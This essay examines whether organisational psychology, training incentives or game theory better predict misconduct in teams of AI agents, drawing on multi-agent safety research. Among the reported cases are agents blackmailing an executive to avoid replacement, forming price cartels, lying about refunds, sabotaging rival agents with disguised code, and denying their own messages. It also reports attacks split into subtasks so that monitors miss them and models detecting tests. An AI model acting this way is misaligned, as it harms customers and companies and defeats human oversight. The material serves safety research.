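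Kürtz bases one of his predictions on how employees get round security measures that are awkward to use. He expects an agent to do something similar when it looks for information. It may choose a malicious web page with clean, readable text over a legitimate source that requires a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. This prediction is specific enough to test, and it suggests giving agents easy access to trusted sources as a countermeasure. However, an engineer could have made the same prediction from the fact that CAPTCHAs block programs, and Kürtz has not tested it on agents. Some of his matches are also loose. For example, managers can change a company's culture, and cultures differ between companies, but a model brings the same training to every company that uses it.

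Experiments give the argument from structure mixed support. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups received only an instruction to form teams. Others received set roles, such as programmers and play testers, or a chief executive who assigned the work. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) likewise found no detectable effect of organisational structure on the agents' task output, in a test with preregistered hypotheses. But every version of the team scored 100% on the main measure, so it could not show a difference. These results are a reason not to expect much from assigning job titles. They are poor evidence about misconduct, since the game experiment measured coordination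 and product quality.

A more informative approach is to borrow a task from social psychology. In a "hidden profile" task, all members of a group share some facts that favour the wrong option, and each member also has facts that nobody else knows, which together favour the right one. Human groups tend to discuss the shared facts and choose wrongly. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Research on people supplied both the hypothesis and the test, and the same failure appeared in agents.

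Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, studied what happens when one agent judges the work of others. They copied the procedure of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used real submissions. One agent read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and made a recommendation. A second agent read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. In the critical condition, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it.

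The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. The majority didn't cause all of this, because models that saw only the paper also disagreed with the conference fairly often. After allowing for this, the reviews raised the rate by 17 percentage points on average, by 47 for GLM-5.3 and not at all for Claude Opus 5. The agents were not simply counting votes, since removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the result.

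All eight models worked in the same structure, yet some followed the majority far more than others. An organisation chart can show where to look for a failure, but not how often a particular model will fail there. The chart may also go out of date, because teams that learn to divide the work through training might look much less like a department. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many agent teams rely on elaborate prompts and predicts that this will change as developers train agents to cooperate.

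### Cases from the record and from the field

Public records can include dangers that someone inventing a test scenario has not thought of. They also set out who owed what duty to whom, which is hard to make up convincingly. Besides the conference papers, Xie and colleagues used 120 United States Supreme Court cases and 120 inquiries by British parliamentary committees. Agents playing judges had to check lawyers' claims against the case record, and agents playing committee chairs had to report what witnesses said, including any caveats.

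When the researchers planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument, the judges repeated it as true in only 2.9% of rulings. The committee chairs did much worse. Each selected witness claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a narrow period, and the chairs omitted both from 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model.

The records supplied the setting and the duty in these tests, but the researchers had to add the threat by planting the false facts, having a model write the reviews, and rewriting the witnesses' claims. Only 132 of the 469 parliamentary inquiries they processed contained a suitable pair of opposing witnesses. Records of enforcement actions come closer to supplying the threat, and a later section covers scenarios built from them. These records are biased, though, because they include only illegal misconduct that somebody detected. Well-known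 cases are also likely to be in a model's training data, so an agent might recognise the case and avoid the known outcome.

Social scientists also learn about organisations by watching them. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents their own computers, a group chat and shared goals, and leaves them to work. It began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

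In one project, the agents tried to reduce global poverty by building a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offering it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents began to treat the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and saved this in their memory files to mention in later messages. By the end they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

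Kozobarich links errors like this to the agents' memory process. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it summarises when the file gets too long. This process preserves conclusions better than doubts, so other agents can pick up a false claim and build on it. The structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA arose between levels of management, but a single agent in the Village can lose information in a similar way between sessions.

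Agreement among the agents could also override records. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced timestamped logs of the message. Some agents still began to doubt that the message had existed, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

Because the Village is not a controlled experiment, anecdotes from it cannot show how often such failures happen or whether a different memory system would prevent them, but they can reveal problems that nobody set out to test. The growth of the Heifer claim suggests a threat model in which repeated summaries remove the doubts from a claim until an agent acts on it as fact. Xie and colleagues' test with witnesses measures one step of that process, and a researcher could extend it by passing the same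 claim through several agents in a row. Neither the observation nor the test requires a theory about what the agents feel.

### Remedies that come with the diagnosis

Organisations have long had to protect themselves from their own staff, and some of their methods may work on agents. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* compared a misbehaving model to an insider threat, a trusted employee who starts working against the company. The American government's definition covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agent with access to a company's email can fit it without any hostile motive.

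Francesca Gomez tested such a remedy in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). She used one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which an agent handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. She ran versions of this scenario more than 66,000 times on ten models. Without safeguards, the agents resorted to blackmail in 38.7% of runs on average.

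Research on insiders describes how stress at work can push a vulnerable employee towards harming the organisation, and how a good response can prevent it. Gomez therefore gave the agents an escalation channel, where reporting a concern outside the normal chain of command guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell to 1.2%, and to 0.85% when the agents also received a compliance bulletin.

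This is the best evidence for the argument from remedies, but it comes from a single artificial scenario with one agent, so we can infer little about teams from it. It also doesn't show why the remedy works. An employee may calm down when somebody listens, whereas an agent may simply take a permitted route to the same goal. A company that wants to prevent blackmail can use the channel in either case, provided that it also works in other situations. The finding therefore supports using the remedy, but it doesn't support the psychological explanation that came with it.

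*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) proposes that the American government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI. Many of the current rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model that has access to classified networks. The memo lists what agencies do about human insiders, including checks before they grant access, continuous vetting, monitoring of computer use, and early contact with people who seem to be heading for trouble. For models it recommends adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail.

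The memo does not test these measures, and AI safety researchers were already working on all three. The comparison mainly adds a legal and administrative argument that agencies already accept that they must watch people with this kind of access, so they should watch models too. Early contact with a troubled employee is the most distinctly psychological measure on the list, but the recommendations for models include no equivalent.

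Separation of duties applies more directly to AI agents. Companies divide a sensitive task so that nobody can both do the work and approve it, but they have to trust employees not to share what they know. Software can enforce the division by denying an agent access to a file. In the writing system described in *Artificial Organisations*, the fact-checking agent classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, and quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first submission and the accepted version. However, the 474 tasks included no comparison with an undivided system, and all the agents came from one family of models. The system also wrote most of the paper, under its designer's supervision.

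Adding a second reviewer is not enough to separate duties. In Xie and colleagues' conference test, the agent that made the final decision agreed with the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. It had the authority to disagree, but it was the same model and had read the same documents. A reviewer with different information or a different underlying model might catch more errors.

When Xie and colleagues gave the agent making the final decision a written duty to judge independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it followed the vague majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%. But it also became more likely to reject a majority that had given detailed reasons and agreed with the conference's real decision, following it 91% of the time instead of 99%.

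Protection for dissent is the hardest of these remedies to transfer. It works on people partly by removing the fear of punishment, and an agent has no job to lose. Human institutions also rely on reputation, courts and colleagues' memories to decide whose objection deserves attention, and Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have equivalents. For agents, the useful part may be the guarantee that an objection reaches somebody who can stop the work. In Shen and colleagues' consulting firm, agents objected to the loan plan, but their objections did not stop it.

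## The case for deriving threats from training incentives and system architecture

Theories of workplace misconduct usually explain it partly by what a person wants, fears or resents. Critics doubt that a language model has such motives, and they argue that the human explanations mislead. They would look for threats by starting from what the developer rewarded during training and what the system allows an agent to do. This alternative matters more to a researcher than the criticism, because an imperfect source of hypotheses is still worth using if there is no better one.

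### What the human explanations rely on

Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without permission because they were under pressure to meet sales targets. This pressure works on people who could lose a bonus, a promotion or a job, none of which an AI agent loses when it misses its target. People in Schweitzer's experiment overstated their scores even when no money was at stake, so pay cannot be the whole explanation, but they could still feel embarrassed at having failed.

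Other explanations depend on people's past experience. In Ashforth and Anand's theory, for example, newcomers' early compromises make later ones harder to refuse, but an agent that begins each task with an empty context has no earlier compromise to defend. Resentment over a missed promotion and the loyalty that might lead an employee to lie for colleagues both build up over months, and two agents that started running a minute ago have no such history.

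Agents may still behave as people do, but for a different reason. The researcher then predicts the behaviour correctly but chooses the wrong remedy, such as protecting an agent from dismissal when it only lacks a way to reach the person in charge.

Supporters of organisational psychology can reply that agents have partial substitutes for pay and for a past. The memory files in the AI Village carry an agent's claims from one session to the next. Reward in training resembles pay, but an employee works for a bonus that is still to come, while a model has normally received its last reward before any customer uses it and keeps only the resulting habits. Even that difference is incomplete, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how somebody will grade its output, with apparently modest effects on what it does.

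A related objection is that research on teams may not apply at all to a "team" that is one program calling the same model five times with different prompts. Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that many so-called multi-agent systems lack features that the older research field of that name requires, such as autonomy and social interaction. Other systems are much closer to a group of colleagues. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built themselves tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

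### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, states the anthropomorphism objection most fully. It criticises research on "scheming", which is when a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most of that research concerns single agents rather than organisations, but researchers can easily make the same mistakes when an agent plays an employee.

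They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Researchers collected impressive examples like this without working out how often chance would produce them. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, went through his recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

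Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in well-known AI results. GPT-4 became notorious for pretending to be blind so that a worker on the site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities, the researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers. A simple alternative explanation for these results is that the models were following instructions.

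They make a related complaint about the scenario in which an agent blackmails an employee over an affair. Its designers say the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Gomez's experiment used the same kind of scenario, which supports the simpler explanation that her escalation channel worked by giving the agent another option.

The paper also compares a model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show how an actor would behave off stage, and a model that can play many characters may not have intentions of its own that a test could reveal. If so, researchers who describe a model as "pretending" or "willing" are claiming more than they have observed.

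This criticism of the evidence is persuasive, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, and Summerfield and colleagues do not claim it does. They accept that vague rewards can teach unwanted behaviour, that models are trained on accounts of many human schemes, and that agents already set their own intermediate goals. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an actor's role ends with the play, while a company may keep an agent in one role for as long as it uses it. If the agent has access to the company's email, the messages it writes in character are real messages. The newer *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures besides blackmail in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

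### Famous experiments and job titles

Repeating a classic psychology experiment on language models introduces a confound, because the models may have learned the results from their training data. Milgram's obedience experiments, for example, appear in textbooks, films and many articles. A model given a prompt about a teacher, a learner and a machine that gives shocks may reproduce the ending from those accounts.

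One control is to keep the conditions of Milgram's experiments but change the story. For example, the agent could process payments that customers dispute while a supervisor insists that it continue. If compliance falls when the supervisor leaves or when other agents refuse, as it did in Milgram's experiments, the conditions probably have some effect of their own. Less famous results are also useful, because popular accounts concentrate on the baseline. A model that reproduced the famous figure but not the differences between versions would probably be repeating its training data.

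Supporters of the persona account would say that imitation is the mechanism, so it makes no sense to control for it. They have a point if the agent's real work contains the same cues as the test. But an invoice system does not usually resemble Milgram's laboratory, so a researcher still has to show that the behaviour appears in the invoice system.

Models may also detect that they are being tested, even if they can't identify the test. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time when the UK AI Security Institute asked it to distinguish real deployment records from synthetic copies of the same tasks. This problem affects tests of hypotheses about training as much as tests of hypotheses from psychology.

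Role prompts also make it hard to tell whether an agent is responding to its position or to an order. "You are the sales manager and must reach 25% growth" gives the agent both. If the agent then misleads a customer, a psychologist might point to the pressures of management, but the agent may just be following the order. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing conflicts between goals in a harmless setting, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If a model wavers there too, its wavering over a shutdown order is less sinister than it looks.

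The obvious way to test a role prompt is to run four versions, with the title alone, the target alone, both, and neither. In an invented example, harmful advice appears in 5% of runs with neither, 7% with the title, 30% with the target and 32% with both. The target adds 25 percentage points and the title adds two. A researcher who compared only "both" with "neither" would credit the manager's position with an effect that came almost entirely from the target.

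The harm to the customer is the same either way. But if the target causes it, the operator can delete or qualify a sentence, and rearranging the hierarchy would achieve little.

### From a reward to a threat

The alternative method replaces the question "what would an employee do here?" with four steps.

1. List what each kind of training rewards. The reward that counts is the one the training software gave, which may differ from what the developer wanted.
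2. Work out the easiest ways for an agent to earn each reward. These are the habits that training could teach.
3. List the channels through which agents can leave messages for each other, and the permissions each agent holds.
4. Combine the two lists. A habit becomes a threat when a channel or a permission allows it to do harm.

Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers much of the first two steps for three kinds of training. The table adds a channel or permission and a possible test for each kind.

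| What training rewards | Habits it could teach | What would make them dangerous | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's result, when agents carry out assigned parts | Deferring to other agents, writing very short messages | A shared space where any agent can post an assignment | Have a peer with no authority post a new task, and count the agents that abandon their own |
| Each agent's apparent contribution | Free-riding, exaggerating one's share, obscuring how the work was done | Control over the record of one's own work | Compare each agent's claims with a log it cannot edit |
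| Success against other agents | Deception, seeking power over rivals, refusing to give way | Private messages between competitors, or access to their accounts | Run the same market with and without the private channel |

Even in the cooperative case, which sounds the safest, an agent that has learned to accept whatever an orchestrator assigns may also accept a task from an agent with no right to assign it. Deference of this kind appeared among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI blames it partly on subagent training. Limits on message length may also lead agents to develop a shorthand that human supervisors cannot follow.

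A little arithmetic shows why credit-sharing is risky. Suppose an agent's reward is

r = s × R

where R is the team's score and s is the share of the work that a grader attributes to the agent. With a score of 100 and a share of 25%, the agent receives 25. An hour of useful work might raise the score to 104 and the reward to 26. If the same hour spent on a flattering report raises the share to 30%, the reward is 30. Training would then favour the report.

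Anyone who has worked in an office could guess that agents might exaggerate their contributions as people do. Deriving the threat from training incentives adds a prediction that agents should exaggerate more if their training rewarded individual contributions than if it rewarded only the team's result. A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in which of these was rewarded.

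For competitive training, the exact form of the reward matters. Suppose two sellers agree to raise their prices, and each one's profit rises by the same amount, g. If the reward is the seller's own profit, both gain g. If the reward is the seller's lead over its rival, the agreement gains them nothing:

(π₁ + g) − (π₂ + g) = π₁ − π₂

Here π₁ and π₂ are the profits before the agreement. Rewarding profit therefore encourages two sellers to form a cartel, while rewarding each seller's lead over the other encourages them to damage each other. These cases need different safeguards, but the claim that competition makes agents ruthless would not distinguish between them.

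The obvious countermeasure is to have another model penalise bad behaviour during training. Anderson warns that this may backfire, because training will favour agents that hide the behaviour better if it still earns a high reward.

Some threats follow from the architecture alone. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which went to other Claude agents. If each agent sees only one subtask and each monitor reads only one agent's record, none of them sees the whole attack. This works even if no agent has a bad motive. Anderson notes that researchers had already warned of such decomposition attacks, so this is a successful prediction. It is less clear that reasoning from architecture did better here than organisational research, since Vaughan's concept of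 structural secrecy describes much the same loss of information.

### What happened in the vending machines

The best-documented link between training and misconduct comes from a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating by email. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

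Anderson reports that this misconduct disappeared once the training behind it was removed, but Anthropic's account is narrower. Anthropic confirms in its system card that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and that Opus 4.8, which was not given this training, did not show the same misbehaviour. But that passage is about Vending-Bench 2 rather than the Arena, and it does not mention cartels.

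Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, but no longer deceived others or sought power over them. In one case it agreed to coordinate with its competitors, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

The model also did worse without the training. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. Longer reasoning may explain part of the gap. Opus 4.8 made $5,787 at a lower reasoning setting, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had filled its context and forced it to summarise its memory more often. Still, the training that made Opus 4.7 dishonest seems to have protected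 it from fraudulent suppliers.

Two weeks later, some of the misconduct returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5, a newer Claude model, invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally likely to collude would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had reached a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

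Anthropic had said that it was working on new training to improve business skills without the dishonesty. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later results support the training explanation or count against it unless they know whether Fable 5 and Opus 5 received this new training or some of the old training. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is also not controlled, because successive models usually differ in many ways. Anthropic is in a position to know more, but it does not explain in the passage how it identified the cause.

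Andon Labs found the misconduct by putting models in a market and watching them, and only afterwards explained it by their training. The case is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of the training would have predicted the problem, though it helped with the remedy. It is also unclear why learning to resist hostile agents should lead a model to cheat its own customers. The reward alone does not explain why the habit spread, but the persona account would, since a ruthless trader would cheat customers too.

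Agents may also have something to fear. The simulation includes a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and before one price agreement Opus 4.8 considered whether a competitor might report it. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, the reason it gave tended to be the possible consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 often wrote about ethics. This written reasoning may not reflect what caused the decisions, but one way to test the effect of the reporting tool is to remove it and count the cartels. Research on deterrence in people could have suggested the same experiment.

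### Threats from game theory

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to list these threats in advance. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and classifies the rest by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Objectives | What people want | Example |
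|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars make way for an ambulance by blocking each other |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Agents exhaust a resource they all need |
| Collusion | Competing | Competition | Sellers agree on a price |

The definitions are more precise than everyday usage. Agents have the same objective only if they rank every possible outcome identically, so two agents that each want a prize only one can win have different objectives. When agents' interests partly overlap, an outcome counts as conflict if some alternative would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Two companies can therefore be in conflict without hostility if they miss a deal that would have suited both.

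To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in two. Each model had learned a sensible rule, but the rules conflicted when the models shared a road. Someone who knew the training data could have predicted this exact failure, although doing so would have required little or no theory.

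The taxonomy also lists seven factors that can cause these failures: private information, the way agents are connected, pressures in training and selection, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, difficulty making believable promises, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses. The training pressures include human data as well as competition, so the taxonomy can also include imitation.

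Hammond and colleagues state that these factors "are not specific to AI systems". Economists and mathematicians developed much of game theory to analyse people, firms and states, and the report's cases include German petrol stations and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Researchers who reject organisational psychology in favour of this approach therefore still borrow from the study of human groups. The theory they choose is easier to apply to a machine because they can take its objectives as given and work out what follows, without considering whether anyone feels afraid or ashamed.

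However, analysing incentives also leaves out differences between agents that face the same ones. In five Arena runs, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 joined when invited, and GPT-5.5 always declined. Game theory can identify the incentive to fix prices, which was profitable for all three, but whether each model did so depended on something about the model itself.

An experiment by Anthropic shows the same limit. Three copies of a model each received instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, sometimes with malicious code disguised as another agent's work. An engineer who listed the instructions and permissions could have foreseen the sabotage and withheld the power to disable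 accounts. But the endings varied widely between models. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse because better models pursue their own objectives more effectively. Mythos 5's truces count against the warning about conflict, although Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace.

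Other risk analyses start from the architecture but still draw on some psychology. The six failure modes that Reid and colleagues examine include errors that pass from one agent to the next, which an engineer could identify from a system diagram. They also include conformity bias and poor "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others know and intend), both terms from psychology. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* groups its analysis by who governs the agents, and separates failures in their interaction from failures in governance. This helps operators, who can change permissions in their own systems but not in another company's.

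### What outsiders cannot see

The method's main weakness is that its first step needs information few people have. The Opus 4.8 system card is more than 240 pages long, but its section on training data and process is only about one page. That section says that Anthropic used public, private and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The card mentions the business training that caused trouble in Opus 4.7 much later, in a passage about an outside company's test. Even Anderson, who specialises in multi-agent safety, can say only that Anthropic is probably doing subagent training similar to OpenAI's.

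A bank that builds a team of agents from another company's model can carry out the steps that concern architecture, because it knows which agents can message each other and which can move money. It has to guess how the model was trained, or test the model and infer the training from its behaviour. Developers know how they trained the model, but Anthropic's word "inadvertently" suggests that they can't always foresee what it will learn. Since the reward used to train a model is usually a trade secret, an independent researcher may find organisational psychology useful simply because its findings are published.

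## The case for borrowing claims about structure but not about motives

One of Darley and Latané's explanations of the bystander effect, diffusion of responsibility, requires someone who can feel responsible. Another is that each bystander mistakenly believes somebody else has already called for help. This requires only a group whose members cannot see what the others have done, a condition that five programs with separate message logs also meet.

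The intermediate view of organisational psychology builds on this difference. A finding about people should hold for any agents if it depends only on limited information, divided tasks or imperfect observation. One that depends on feelings or careers should hold only if somebody shows that AI agents have a working substitute for them. The table applies this test to five findings.

| Finding about people | What it requires | Does a team of agents have it? |
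|---|---|---|
| An objection disappears on its way to the top managers | Reports that leave things out | Usually, and the messages will show it |
| A witness assumes that someone else has called for help | Members who cannot see each other's actions | Yes, unless they share a log |
| A group overlooks a fact that only one member knows | Members who mention only part of what they know | Often, and the messages will show it |
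| A newcomer who made small compromises finds it hard to refuse larger ones | Memory of past acts and a wish to defend them | Some agents have the memory, but the wish is uncertain |
| An employee who missed a promotion harms the company | A career and resentment | No known equivalent |

### When a finding should transfer

The division into positive, negative and neutral analogy comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). In her main example, physicists compare gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide (the positive analogy), but only the balls have colours (the negative analogy).

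Hesse also required that the cause in the source not depend on anything the target is known to lack. Agents have no salary, so a finding explained by the fear of losing one fails this condition. A finding explained by missing information passes, but that only makes it worth testing.

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), another philosopher, Daniel Steel, described the difficulty that remains. To apply a result from rats to humans, a researcher needs to know that the same mechanism operates in humans. But a researcher who knew how the human mechanism worked would not need the rats. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle. He proposed comparing the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ and where a difference would affect the outcome. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists could judge which animal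 was the better guide to humans by comparing how all three species break the poison down, without knowing everything about how the cancer develops.

The circular reasoning is easier to avoid with agents than with employees. A researcher can check whether an objection reached the manager agent's context without knowing why the agent approved the plan. Structural findings mostly concern stages like this one, which the logs record, but a finding about shame does not concern any such stage.

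### Translating one finding

A researcher can translate a finding about people into a prediction about agents in four steps.

1. Restate the finding without words for motives or feelings.
2. Name the property of the group that the restated finding needs.
3. Check whether the agent system has that property.
4. Derive a prediction that could fail.

The best example is the hidden-profile task from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Groups of students read about candidates for an office and then discussed whom to choose. When every member read everything, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. In other groups, each member's sheet left out some of the best candidate's strengths, so a weaker candidate looked better. Most of these groups chose wrongly, even though their members together had all the facts.

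A smaller version shows why. Three people choose between candidate A, who has four strengths, and candidate B, who has three. All of them know B's three strengths and one of A's, and each also knows one of A's strengths that the other two don't. So everyone starts out knowing three of B's strengths and two of A's, although the group together knows all four of A's.

Explanations of the human result often mention motives. People may enjoy hearing others confirm what they already know, for instance, or dislike contradicting a consensus. Without the motives, the finding is that a fact is more likely to come up if more members know it. The property it needs is that members mention only part of what they know. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it comes up is

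1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know it. This is the same formula as for bystanders. If p is 0.5, a fact that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time, and a fact that one person knows comes up 50% of the time. On average, the discussion will then include about 2.6 of B's strengths and 2.4 of A's. B comes out ahead although nobody was trying to please anyone. A overtakes B only when p is above about 0.63.

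Agents may have this property for different reasons than people do. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list two other causes of the human failure: there can be too much information to remember, and people more easily recall facts that support their first preference. An agent with a page of facts in its context is unlikely to forget them, but it may still write a short message that gives its conclusion and only two of its reasons. A researcher can measure p directly by counting how many of its facts each agent mentions.

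If the sampling explanation is right, a group should choose correctly much more often when every agent has to list all its facts before anyone states a preference. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, and the agents must be ignoring or misjudging facts they have received.

Research on people suggests further tests of agents. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which groups of students discussed a murder mystery, some believing they had enough evidence to solve it and others believing they did not. The experiment tested whether people overlook fewer facts when they think a task has a provably correct answer. Trying this on agents would take one extra sentence in the prompt.

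### Hidden profiles among agents

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 tasks of this kind and ran them on 15 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents need both facts to rule out the bridge.

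Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested groups of people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and a third for the agents. When GPT-4.1 had all the facts, it used them better than people did, but groups of GPT-4.1 agents were worse than groups of people at pooling them. Reid and colleagues expect this pattern more generally. They think agents often fail in similar ways to human teams, but that these failures can be more common because agents reason differently.

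GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. From its 200 candidates, Li and colleagues kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some of them. This selection guarantees a low score before discussion, but discussion could still have helped, so the main result stands.

Two other results fit the sampling explanation. Accuracy fell as groups got larger, as the formula predicts, because each new member adds another chance for a shared fact to come up but no chance for a fact that only one existing member knows. A simple set of rules for how the agents should communicate also improved the results substantially across model families. But the researchers also found that agents could use the decisive facts once someone disclosed them, and that they rarely considered what others might know but had not said. An agent that asked the others for missing facts could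 succeed in the same group, so the way information is divided makes the failure possible but not certain.

Anthropic's groups chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring and buying property, and their accuracy depended heavily on the model. Groups of Mythos 5 usually chose correctly, but no other model's groups were right more than 36% of the time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled most of these groups.

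Anthropic reports that groups of more intelligent models perform better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic's result is not strong evidence of a general trend, because it compared only its own models and much of the difference comes from Mythos 5. Knowing the share of facts that Mythos 5 agents mention would help to show whether they do better because they disclose more or because they listen better.

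The research on people was useful even if, as a sceptic could say, any engineer knows that splitting up information is risky. An engineer might still expect the agents to fix this by talking to each other, and the research gave a reason to doubt that. It also supplied the comparison with a fully informed agent, without which a bad decision could look like poor reasoning when the cause was missing information.

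In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied a different effect of limited information. Each agent sees a piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents exchange guesses about the country. In one version, they talk in pairs, and each remembers at most eight messages. With GPT-4o agents, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Larger groups agreed on the wrong country less often but split into camps more often. In one run with 64 agents, some settled on France and others on Peru.

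Engelland (2026) reports in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* that Pavlova thinks the camps probably come from how the agents are connected, not from habits learned from people. The best support is a mathematical model of the group that reproduces the pattern without any human text. The model does not rule out a contribution from learned habits, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to real groups of agents.

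Engelland adds that if structure is the cause, better prompts will not easily help. The experiments only partly support this. When every agent could see all the guesses, new instructions on how to weigh them raised the average share of agents that ended with the right answer from 54% to 81%. When the agents talked in pairs, encouraging them to rely on each other helped only up to a point, beyond which it spread mistakes.

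### Roles that drift from the facts

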